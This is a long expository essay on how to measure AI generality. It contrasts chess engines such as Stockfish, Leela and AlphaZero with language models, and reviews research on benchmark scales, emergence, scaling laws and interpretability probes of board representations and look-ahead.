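Treating a score as missing makes sense when nobody has run the test. If a language model has no result on one mathematics benchmark, its results on others are a reasonable guide to what it would have scored. But a chess engine has no scores on other tests because we already know it would fail them. If we leave those tests out, we assume that the engine's chess score predicts its other scores, and Stockfish got its IQ of 153 from this assumption.

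Zeros are right for measuring how much a system can do, because the engine's failures are real. To predict its chess, it's better to leave the engine off the scale and quote a chess rating, since the zeros would be misleading. Item response theory assumes that a system strong enough for a hard benchmark will do even better on an easy one. A chess engine violates this assumption so thoroughly that no single value of C can describe it.

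### Average success and difficulty

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality directly instead of looking for a hidden ability. It defines generality as a system's average performance over a set of tasks, each weighted by its probability. This resembles Legg and Hutter's sum, except that the weights depend on which tasks matter to the evaluator instead of on program length. Every task needs a score, so a task the system cannot answer counts as zero. If chess has 1% of the total weight, a perfect chess engine scores 1%.

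Two systems with the same average can fail in different ways. One may fail only at the hardest tasks and the other at a scattering of easy and hard ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second measure, based on how success changes with difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. They measure generality as 1/S, reasoning that a general system solves the easier tasks and its success rate then falls sharply as difficulty increases.

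This formula can wrongly rate a chess engine as more general than an all-rounder. An all-rounder that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond has an S² of 5.33 and therefore a generality of 0.43. An engine that solves only the 1% of those tasks that involve chess has an S² of 0.0533 and a generality of 4.3, ten times as high. Dividing S² by the total amount of success would only make the two systems tie. Chess problems, like other tasks, range from easy to hard, so a measure based only on difficulty cannot show that all the engine's successes are in one subject. The simple average of each system's results distinguishes them much better.

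### Scales for separate demands

Asking what makes each task difficult is more informative. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) rates test questions on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Levels run from 0 to 5 and above. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which its chance of success falls to one half. Each system gets a profile of abilities instead of a single total, and this profile can help predict whether the system will succeed at a new question whose demands are known.

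A capability scale does not give a useful rating of Stockfish's logical reasoning. Suppose a hard chess position rates 4 for logical reasoning and a simple syllogism rates 1. Stockfish solves the first and cannot attempt the second. If we exclude the questions it cannot attempt, its logical reasoning is at level 4 or higher, and the profile predicts that it will solve other level-4 problems, such as a difficult proof. If we count those questions as failures, its success rate may never reach one half at any level, and it would then be rated as having no ability to reason.

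The scales are based on the assumption that a demand for logical reasoning draws on the same ability wherever it appears. This is plausible for a language model, which processes a chess position and a syllogism with the same network and reasons about both in words, but it is false for Stockfish. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales for language models, so this limits comparisons between the two kinds of system but is not a fault in the scales. A language model's profile could also help explain a poor chess result by indicating whether the model is weak at spatial reasoning in general or only at chess.

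### A grid with a place for Stockfish

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), by a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, rates systems separately on performance and generality. The performance scale starts at "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems match at least 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, and "superhuman" systems outperform everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. The paper classifies Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging general AI.

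The grid's narrow column rates a system only on its chosen task, so Stockfish's inability to understand French doesn't affect its rating. In the general column, failures count because a system has to reach a given level on most of a wide range of tasks. If we moved Stockfish to the general column, it would drop from the top of the grid to the bottom.

The grid describes both systems accurately without ranking one above the other, which should suit those who doubt that a single scale exists. But it has only two columns for breadth, so an engine that also plays Fischer random chess, a program that plays every common board game and a model that answers only medical questions would all count as narrow. In the general column, whether a current language model is "competent" or "expert" depends on which tasks make up the wide range, and Morris and colleagues do not supply a fixed list.

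### A scale built on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) do supply one in *A Definition of AGI*. As Krakauer describes it, their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built largely from correlations between tests. The ten abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and each is worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. GPT-5 lost all 10% for one ability because it could not store new long-term memories.

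A chess engine would score approximately zero, and improving its play would not raise the score because chess is not on the list. Leaving out the abilities it lacks would leave nothing to average. The language model is far ahead on this scale because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to measure how closely a system matches the range of human abilities, and language models match much more of that range.

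The equal weights and the list are open to question even for language models. The ten abilities are distinct in people because some human test scores vary together more closely than others. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four such groups in language models, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Besides the general factor, they found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. Their reasoning tests were not very good, which may be why the other groups didn't appear. But if reading and knowledge are almost one ability in a language model, a scale that gives each of them 10% counts the same strength twice. There is no strong reason to expect the human groups to reappear, because language models acquire their abilities from the text and tasks that developers train them on, not by growing up as people do.

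## What knowing the training method does and does not predict

If language models get their abilities from training, we might hope to work out what they can do from a description of that training. People often argue that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next word, and others argue that a chess engine does not understand chess because it only searches. If both arguments worked, we could dismiss both systems without testing either.

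### The missing premises

Some people argue that language models cannot reason because developers trained them to predict text. This argument depends on the premise that such training never makes a system able to reason. People who use the argument rarely state this premise, although it is the point in dispute.

Predicting text may require more than knowing which words tend to follow others. If a text contains "4,817 × 3,206 =", the next number is 15,443,302. A model has probably never seen this calculation, so it cannot reliably predict the answer without doing something equivalent to multiplication. Similarly, it cannot reliably predict the solution printed under a new chess problem without doing something equivalent to solving it. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has similarly argued that predicting text well requires an understanding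 of the world.

Sutskever's argument also has a gap, because perfect prediction would require a great deal of reasoning but no model predicts perfectly. Long multiplications make up a tiny part of text, so a model can become much better at predicting text on average while still getting nearly all of them wrong. We have to test models to find out which abilities their training produced.

The word "only" is also out of date, because later training rewards models for following instructions and solving problems correctly. A finished model still produces one token at a time, but that describes the form of its output. It doesn't show that the model cannot reason, since people who can reason also type one letter at a time.

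The argument about chess engines depends on the premise that a system that searches cannot understand. It also exaggerates how much of an engine's skill comes from search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament in which some engines played both with and without search. Leela was rated 2858 with 400 search passes per move and 2418 when it chose the move its network valued most. For AlphaZero, the figures were 2470 and 1992. Search added between 400 and 500 points to each engine's rating, but both networks could judge positions quite well without it.

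A chess engine may still lack understanding in some sense, since it can't explain its moves or do anything but play chess. But removing its search would not give it these abilities. Reasoning models also consider moves and replies before they choose, so if search ruled out understanding, they would lack it too.

More careful sceptics base their arguments on limits in the data, the architecture or the computing power. A model cannot learn a distinction that is missing from its training data. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. The Yale Review essay defends this view by arguing that people learn by acting in the world and caring about the results. A clearer case comes from chess, where a draw can result when the same position occurs three times. A network given only the current position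 cannot determine how often it has occurred before.

A network's architecture limits how many successive steps it can calculate. A network with 16 layers performs 16 rounds of calculation for each output, so if finding a checkmate takes more successive steps than that, the network cannot work it out in a single pass, however long it trains. Even if the data contain a skill and the network could represent it, finding the right weights might take more computing power than anyone has.

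These limits are real, but they don't follow from training a model to predict, and they can change. Developers can add the missing information to the input, train for longer, or let a model write out its reasoning, so that each new token starts another pass through the layers. Anyone making this kind of argument therefore has to say which limit applies to which task, and finding out usually takes an experiment.

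### Chess networks built like language models

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of Stockfish's ability a network could learn without searching. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate fell into. The network rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value, without examining the opponent's replies.

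In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, above that of the median grandmaster. It can't have done this by memorising, because nearly every game soon reaches a position it has never seen. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of these started from a position in its training data.

Against other programs, the network was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates was rated 2713. At those ratings, the network would be expected to score about 8 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Its higher rating of 2895 came from games against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that it may do better against people because they resign lost positions, because people and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, or because programs punish its tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had a little help from Stockfish,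 which checked its five best moves and chose among them when all five seemed at least 99% certain to win.

Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, instead started with a language model, one of Meta's Llama models with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained it further to name Stockfish's preferred move. The prompt gave the position and a list of the legal moves. The share of positions in which the model named Stockfish's move rose from 0.6% to about 58%. They estimated the model's rating at 2630 from 1,000 games against each of 11 weakened levels of Stockfish. They had the resources for only one training run. The rating also depends on the nominal strengths of those levels, so we can't compare it directly with the Lichess figures.

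Other attempts to teach chess to a pretrained language model have gone much worse. Bhaskar and colleagues write that earlier projects reached only modest strength, which is one reason they joined their model to Leela. Junkin and Nathanson also trained a smaller language model, Pythia, which won games only against the six weakest levels of Stockfish. They report that a version of GPT-2 that another group trained on chess lost every game to the weakest level by making illegal moves.

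Networks trained from scratch differ widely too:

| Network | What it learned to predict | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | Stockfish's estimate for each move | 2299 | Lichess, against programs |
| Mészáros and colleagues, 270 million parameters | Stockfish's move | 1550 | Lichess |
| Junkin and Nathanson, reading positions | Stockfish's move | 2680 | Weakened Stockfish |
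| Junkin and Nathanson, reading lists of moves | The next character in records of Stockfish's games | 2000 | Weakened Stockfish |

All four are transformers that learned to predict something Stockfish produced. The two networks with 270 million parameters are about 750 points apart, and Junkin and Nathanson's two are 680 apart. Someone who knew only that a network was a transformer trained by prediction could not tell whether it would play like a club player or a grandmaster.

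Nor could we infer from this description how many other things the network could do. Ruoss and colleagues' network outputs only ranges of winning chances, so it cannot write words. Junkin and Nathanson's Llama model could handle ordinary language before its chess training, but they rewarded it only for chess moves and did not test whether it kept its other abilities. Ruoss and colleagues list gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with a rating of 1755 against programs. It is much weaker at chess than their network, but it can also write essays and answer questions. It can do more mainly because OpenAI trained it on text about nearly everything.

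A complete description of the training, with all the data and settings, would determine what a network can do, since training is a calculation that someone could repeat. But to find out from this description what the network can do, we would have to run the training and test the result. The arguments about prediction and search were supposed to let us judge a network's abilities without doing either.

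### Playing better than the people in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a network trained to predict chess moves can beat every player it learned from. Junkin and Nathanson write that the players' skill sets an upper limit on such a model. This is true of a network that plays each move exactly as often as the players do, which will perform at their average level.

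Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on records of Lichess games, one character at a time, and excluded games by players above a certain rating. They gave the networks neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They then had each network play 300 games against Stockfish at three strength levels. The network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at roughly 1500, and so did the one with a limit of 1300.

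The improvement comes from how the software picks a move from the network's probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, changes them as follows:

new probability of a move ∝ (old probability)^(1/τ)

Suppose that 40% of players find the good move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among six different mistakes, at 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the network copies these proportions and plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability, which gives 0.16 for the good move and 0.01 for each mistake. The good move's share rises to 0.16/0.22, or 73%. At a temperature of 0.001, which produced the ratings of about 1500, the network plays it almost every time. A low temperature works like a vote among the players, which removes mistakes that only a few of them make.

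Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a network that perfectly imitates the players in its data can never outperform the best of them at a temperature of 1. It can at a lower temperature, but only if the most popular move is usually a good one. If 55% of players fall for the same trap, a network at a very low temperature will make the same mistake almost every time.

The variety of players' mistakes may explain why a third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Players rated 1000 make many different mistakes, so a vote among their moves can reach a playing strength of 1500. Stronger players choose more similar moves, so a vote has fewer individual mistakes to remove. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this similarity by measuring the variety of moves in common positions.

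Lowering the temperature raised the share of the network's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This raised its chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per move, but the gain was more than five points in some positions, and a few such positions can decide a game.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their networks reason in new ways. They write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways a model can exceed its data sources. It can average out their errors, rely on whichever source is best for each question, or generalise to questions that none of them could answer. The chess experiment is evidence for averaging, but the claim that a text predictor cannot exceed its text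 is really about generalising.

### An algorithm that no text contained

A result from November 2026 is much better evidence that a system trained on text can generalise in this way. If a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link, the cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to sort the links by price and add them one by one, skipping any that would close a loop. Sorting many links takes extra time, so computer scientists looked for a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links.

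In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method that uses random choices to achieve this on average. The best guarantee without random choices, which Bernard Chazelle published in 2000, took very slightly more than proportional time. Lecture notes from the University of Alberta list closing this gap as an open problem. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them on his blog as writing that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work.

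Astra could not have copied this algorithm, because nobody had written one down. It also could not have averaged out experts' errors, because no group of experts already had the answer mostly right. A system that learned from human text can therefore produce something important that the text did not contain.

The text still contributed a great deal to results of this kind. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model solved ten open problems that Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, describes as significant. For one of them, it proved that some groups, which are algebraic structures, are not "sofic". Roughly, a group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it, much as a game on a small board might approximate one on an infinite board. According to Infostart's *Magyar matematikus munkáján alapszik az OpenAI tudományos áttörése* (2026), a Hungarian news report,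 the proof built on work by the mathematician Gábor Kun, who had shown that, for certain groups, the approximation splits into separate well-connected pieces. Kun and Andreas Thom had also proved a theorem that applies when there is just one such piece. Both results were already published, and the model found a new way to match up the pieces so that it could use the theorem.

After learning to predict text, OpenAI's models were also trained with rewards for correct solutions, so these results do not show that predicting text is enough by itself. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone has written the solution before. In this respect it resembles AlphaZero's self-play, in which human skill didn't limit what the network could learn.

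Training on checked answers can make a rare success common. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once. If a computer can identify the correct attempt, training can reinforce it. A network trained only to copy text can't learn from its best attempts this way.

Time to reason also matters. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others. It used an average of three hours of computing at its "Pro" level on each question, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #189*. Separating the contributions of text, later training and reasoning time would require giving the same problems to the same network before its later training, with the same amount of time to reason. We can't infer from the spanning-tree result how that network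 would do.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

People often call such abilities emergent. In one of the word's two uses, it means that training did not directly target the ability. Zhang and colleagues' networks learned to play whole games of chess, although training rewarded them only for predicting characters. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to judge moves, so its chess skill is not emergent in this sense. Untargeted abilities are a problem for any argument that a system can do only what its training rewarded.

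Others call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that we could not have predicted by extending the smaller models' results. In one example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If such jumps are common, knowing that a company will use the same method on a larger scale does little to help us predict what the next model will do.

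Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the expected score is p^10. The last column applies the same calculation to making 40 legal moves in a row:

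| Accuracy per step (p) | Ten steps all correct | 40 legal moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | 2.8% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 12.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 66.9% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% hardly changes the ten-step score, but raising it from 80% to 95% increases the score from 11% to 60%. A researcher who saw only the ten-step scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly, even though the model had been improving steadily.

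Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, performance rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping.

An experiment by Ruoss and colleagues shows a similar effect in chess. They varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping its total size the same. Going from four layers to eight raised the share of ordinary positions in which it chose Stockfish's move from 44.3% to 60.7%. The same change raised its success at puzzles, where it had to get every move of the solution right, from 40.5% to 79.5%. The puzzles used different positions, so the need to get every move right may not fully explain why the puzzle score rose more.

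Ruoss and colleagues also write that strong chess "only" emerges with enough data and a large enough model. However, their three main networks show no sudden jump in tournament rating, which rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation makes a jump less mysterious but no less important. For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. A proof with nine correct steps out of ten does not prove the theorem, and a player who makes 39 legal moves and then an illegal one may forfeit the game. The explanation does mean that we can sometimes predict a jump by measuring accuracy per step in smaller models. To do that, we have to know what the steps are and whether their errors are independent, which is hard for a task like finding a new algorithm.

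Some jumps in performance also seem to remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their average prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scores gave partial credit.

### What the training method does predict

That average prediction error, called the loss, is what the method predicts best. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

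L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling both lowers the loss to 1.89. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, e^L, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Here the doubling lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.6. The constants depend on the text and the type of network, so a developer has to fit them again for a different setup. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI recently published how the perplexity of its models has improved over time and proposed using it to help pace AI development.

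A model's overall loss is a poor measure of any one ability, because it averages over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from a chess game. If the model's loss on those tokens fell from 2 to 1, a very large improvement in predicting chess moves, its overall loss would fall by only 0.0001. Doubling the model's size and its training data would lower the overall loss far more. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore differ greatly at chess.

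The input format also helps predict how well a network will play. A network that reads a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are before it can judge the position, and probes of such networks suggest that some do. It should therefore play worse than a network that reads the position directly. Junkin and Nathanson compared two networks of the same size. The one that read lists of moves named Stockfish's best move about 40% of the time, and the one that read positions did so more than 60% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the networks also learned from different games.

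Smaller details of format can matter even more. The Llama model failed to learn chess at all with its standard tokenizer, which sometimes combined neighbouring pieces, such as a pawn and a king, into one token. It learned well after Junkin and Nathanson gave every piece and every empty square its own token.

The training method can also suggest where a system will be weak. Ruoss and colleagues' network and the Llama model both receive only the current position as input, so neither can detect when a position is about to occur for the third time. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for this.

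Someone who had read only the description of the training could have predicted another weakness of their network. It learned to predict Stockfish's estimates, which put a forced checkmate in three moves and one in five in the same top range, at 100%, so nothing in its training favored the faster win. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any, and could end up drawing or even losing. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the moves in such positions.

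Language models are likely to do worse on problems unlike those in their training text. The Yale Review essay reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. It also describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever their size. School problems seldom include a number that the solver should ignore, so a model that has learned from them might subtract the five. All the models in the test did substantially worse with such details added.

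We can use these predictions to decide what to test, but not to tell whether a current model will fail. Developers can add later problems to the training data or reward a model for ignoring irrelevant details, and models that reason at length can catch some of their own mistakes. We also can't infer from the training method how a network arrives at its answers. Two chess networks could learn from the same positions and choose the same moves, even if one recognises familiar patterns and the other works out what will happen a few moves later.

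## Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can sometimes tell two such networks apart by examining their activations, the numbers a network calculates between its input and its output. Every layer of a transformer produces hundreds or thousands of activations for each token or square. They have no labels, so researchers need ways to work out what they represent.

### Probes and interventions

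A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations. To find out whether a network that takes lists of chess moves as input keeps track of the board, we can run it on thousands of games, record its activations and train a probe to predict from them which piece, if any, is on e4. We then test the probe on new games. Researchers often use a linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, because it can do very little calculation of its own.

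A more powerful probe might itself work out the board from traces of the moves. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Even a random network passes on some information about its input, so the test is how much better the probe does on the trained network.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it, just as a person's accent may reveal where they grew up without affecting how they play chess. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations, let the network finish its calculation and check whether the output changes as expected. For example, if they erase a bishop from the network's internal board, the network should stop suggesting moves with that bishop.

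### A board inside an Othello model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a small transformer that they had trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. The transformer received only lists of the squares where players had placed discs, not the board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top suggestion was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because its error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible first moves and trained the model again.

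Linear probes did badly at classifying squares as black, white or empty. The best one misclassified 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% when applied to a network with random weights. A probe that was itself a small neural network misclassified only 1.7% on the trained network, but at least 25.4% on the random one. The trained network therefore did represent the state of the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, later showed that a linear probe also works if it is trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, so whose disc it is matters more than its colour. A probe can therefore fail because researchers have tested for the wrong property.

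Li and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probe's output changed for one disc. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention cut the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model couldn't have seen such boards in training, so this is good evidence that it works out legal moves from its internal board.

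The result extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models also represented the board in similar ways.

### A chess board recovered from text

Interventions had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games, perhaps because there were too few games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tried chess, where human games are plentiful. He trained two networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, won 64% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which he estimates is rated about 1300 Elo.

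A linear probe correctly identified what was on 99.6% of the squares, or about one mistake every four boards. On a network with random weights, it was right for 74.7% of the squares, or about 16 mistakes per board. That baseline is high partly because at least half the squares on a chess board are empty at any point in a game.

Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the internal board, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Before the intervention, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it kept moving that piece. Afterwards, 92.0% were legal. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

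The network also represented how good the players were. A probe could tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a random network. Karvonen made the network play better by adding to its activations the difference between those for strong and weak players. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against Stockfish's weakest level rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that random openings resemble weak play, so the network predicts that more weak moves will follow. If so, a match can understate how well a text predictor can play.

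It is less clear how such a network calculates the board. Mei proposes an algorithm for one such network in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*.

### Look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela's network represents future moves. Finding the current board inside the network would prove little, because the network receives it as input. The researchers removed the search program and studied only the network that suggests moves. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

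To test this, the researchers made a second version of each position with a small change that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. Then, using a technique called activation patching, they ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. Replacing the activations for the square where White's second move would land had a large effect. In the tenth layer, it was equivalent on average to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

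The network passes information between squares through components called attention heads. One head often carried information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the strength of that connection to zero, changing just one of about 1.5 million such values in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. They also trained a probe that predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a random network.

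These figures come from selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. They showed that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. They also followed only one line of play in each position, whereas a search program compares many.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that Leela compares lines. When he disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. He also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other patterns. Leela's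 look-ahead is probably less uniform than that of a minimax program, which uses the same procedure in all these cases.

Leela's network can also find the right move internally and then choose a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the solution but the final output did not. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the player's next move after the correct one with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

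The last layers seem to favour safe moves, but 87.3% of these solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had missed before and to miss 129 that it had solved. Training had not rewarded the mistakes, because the search that generates Leela's training targets would have chosen the correct move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it determined the move would have predicted the wrong output on every one of these puzzles.

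### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned without seeing a human game, but its network contains much of what human players learn. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained linear probes for well over 100 concepts, such as king safety and whether a player can capture the opposing queen, many of them from Stockfish 8's handwritten scoring formula. They repeated this at every layer and at many points in training. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly.

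They also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. The weights that predicted it best were close to the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

This evidence is weaker than the Othello evidence because McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on AlphaZero's activations, and they acknowledge that their method shows only correlations. Their probes mostly explained the earlier layers, and most of the patterns they found in the later layers remain unexplained. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from AlphaZero's activations, so the strongest version may judge threats differently from Stockfish.

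McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random weights. In one well-known opening position, two of the networks gave the Berlin defence, a knight move, a probability of about 90%, and two others gave it less than 8%. Players now consider the Berlin defence about as good as the main alternative. The same training method can therefore produce networks of similar design that give the same move quite different probabilities.

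### New concepts for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not already have. For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two. To check that a direction represented something useful, they used examples of it to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could represent those concepts at least as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

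Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

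Together, the four players went from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the group was very small and the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied other surprising engine moves would have helped rule this out.

Still, the results suggest that chess engines are more than fast calculators. AlphaZero's network seems to contain ideas about chess that world champions can learn from.

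### Local rules that imitate a board

Some of the evidence points the other way. A network might produce a nearly correct board from many narrow rules without learning the general one. One rule might apply only when a player moves to A4, already has a disc on C4 and traps an opposing disc on B4. Hundreds of such rules could get nearly every square right in ordinary games but fail when several lines flip at once. A probe would still find the board in such a network, and interventions on it would still work.

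*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that found a "bag of heuristics" in an Othello model. The study is evidence against the model applying a single general rule, but it doesn't show that the model lacks an internal representation of the board. Programmers also sometimes write long lists of special cases, and the usefulness of such a list depends on how many cases it covers.

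### Maps that don't fit together

An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), shows why making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. If players dropped discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column was full, a program that named a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it kept no record of the board.

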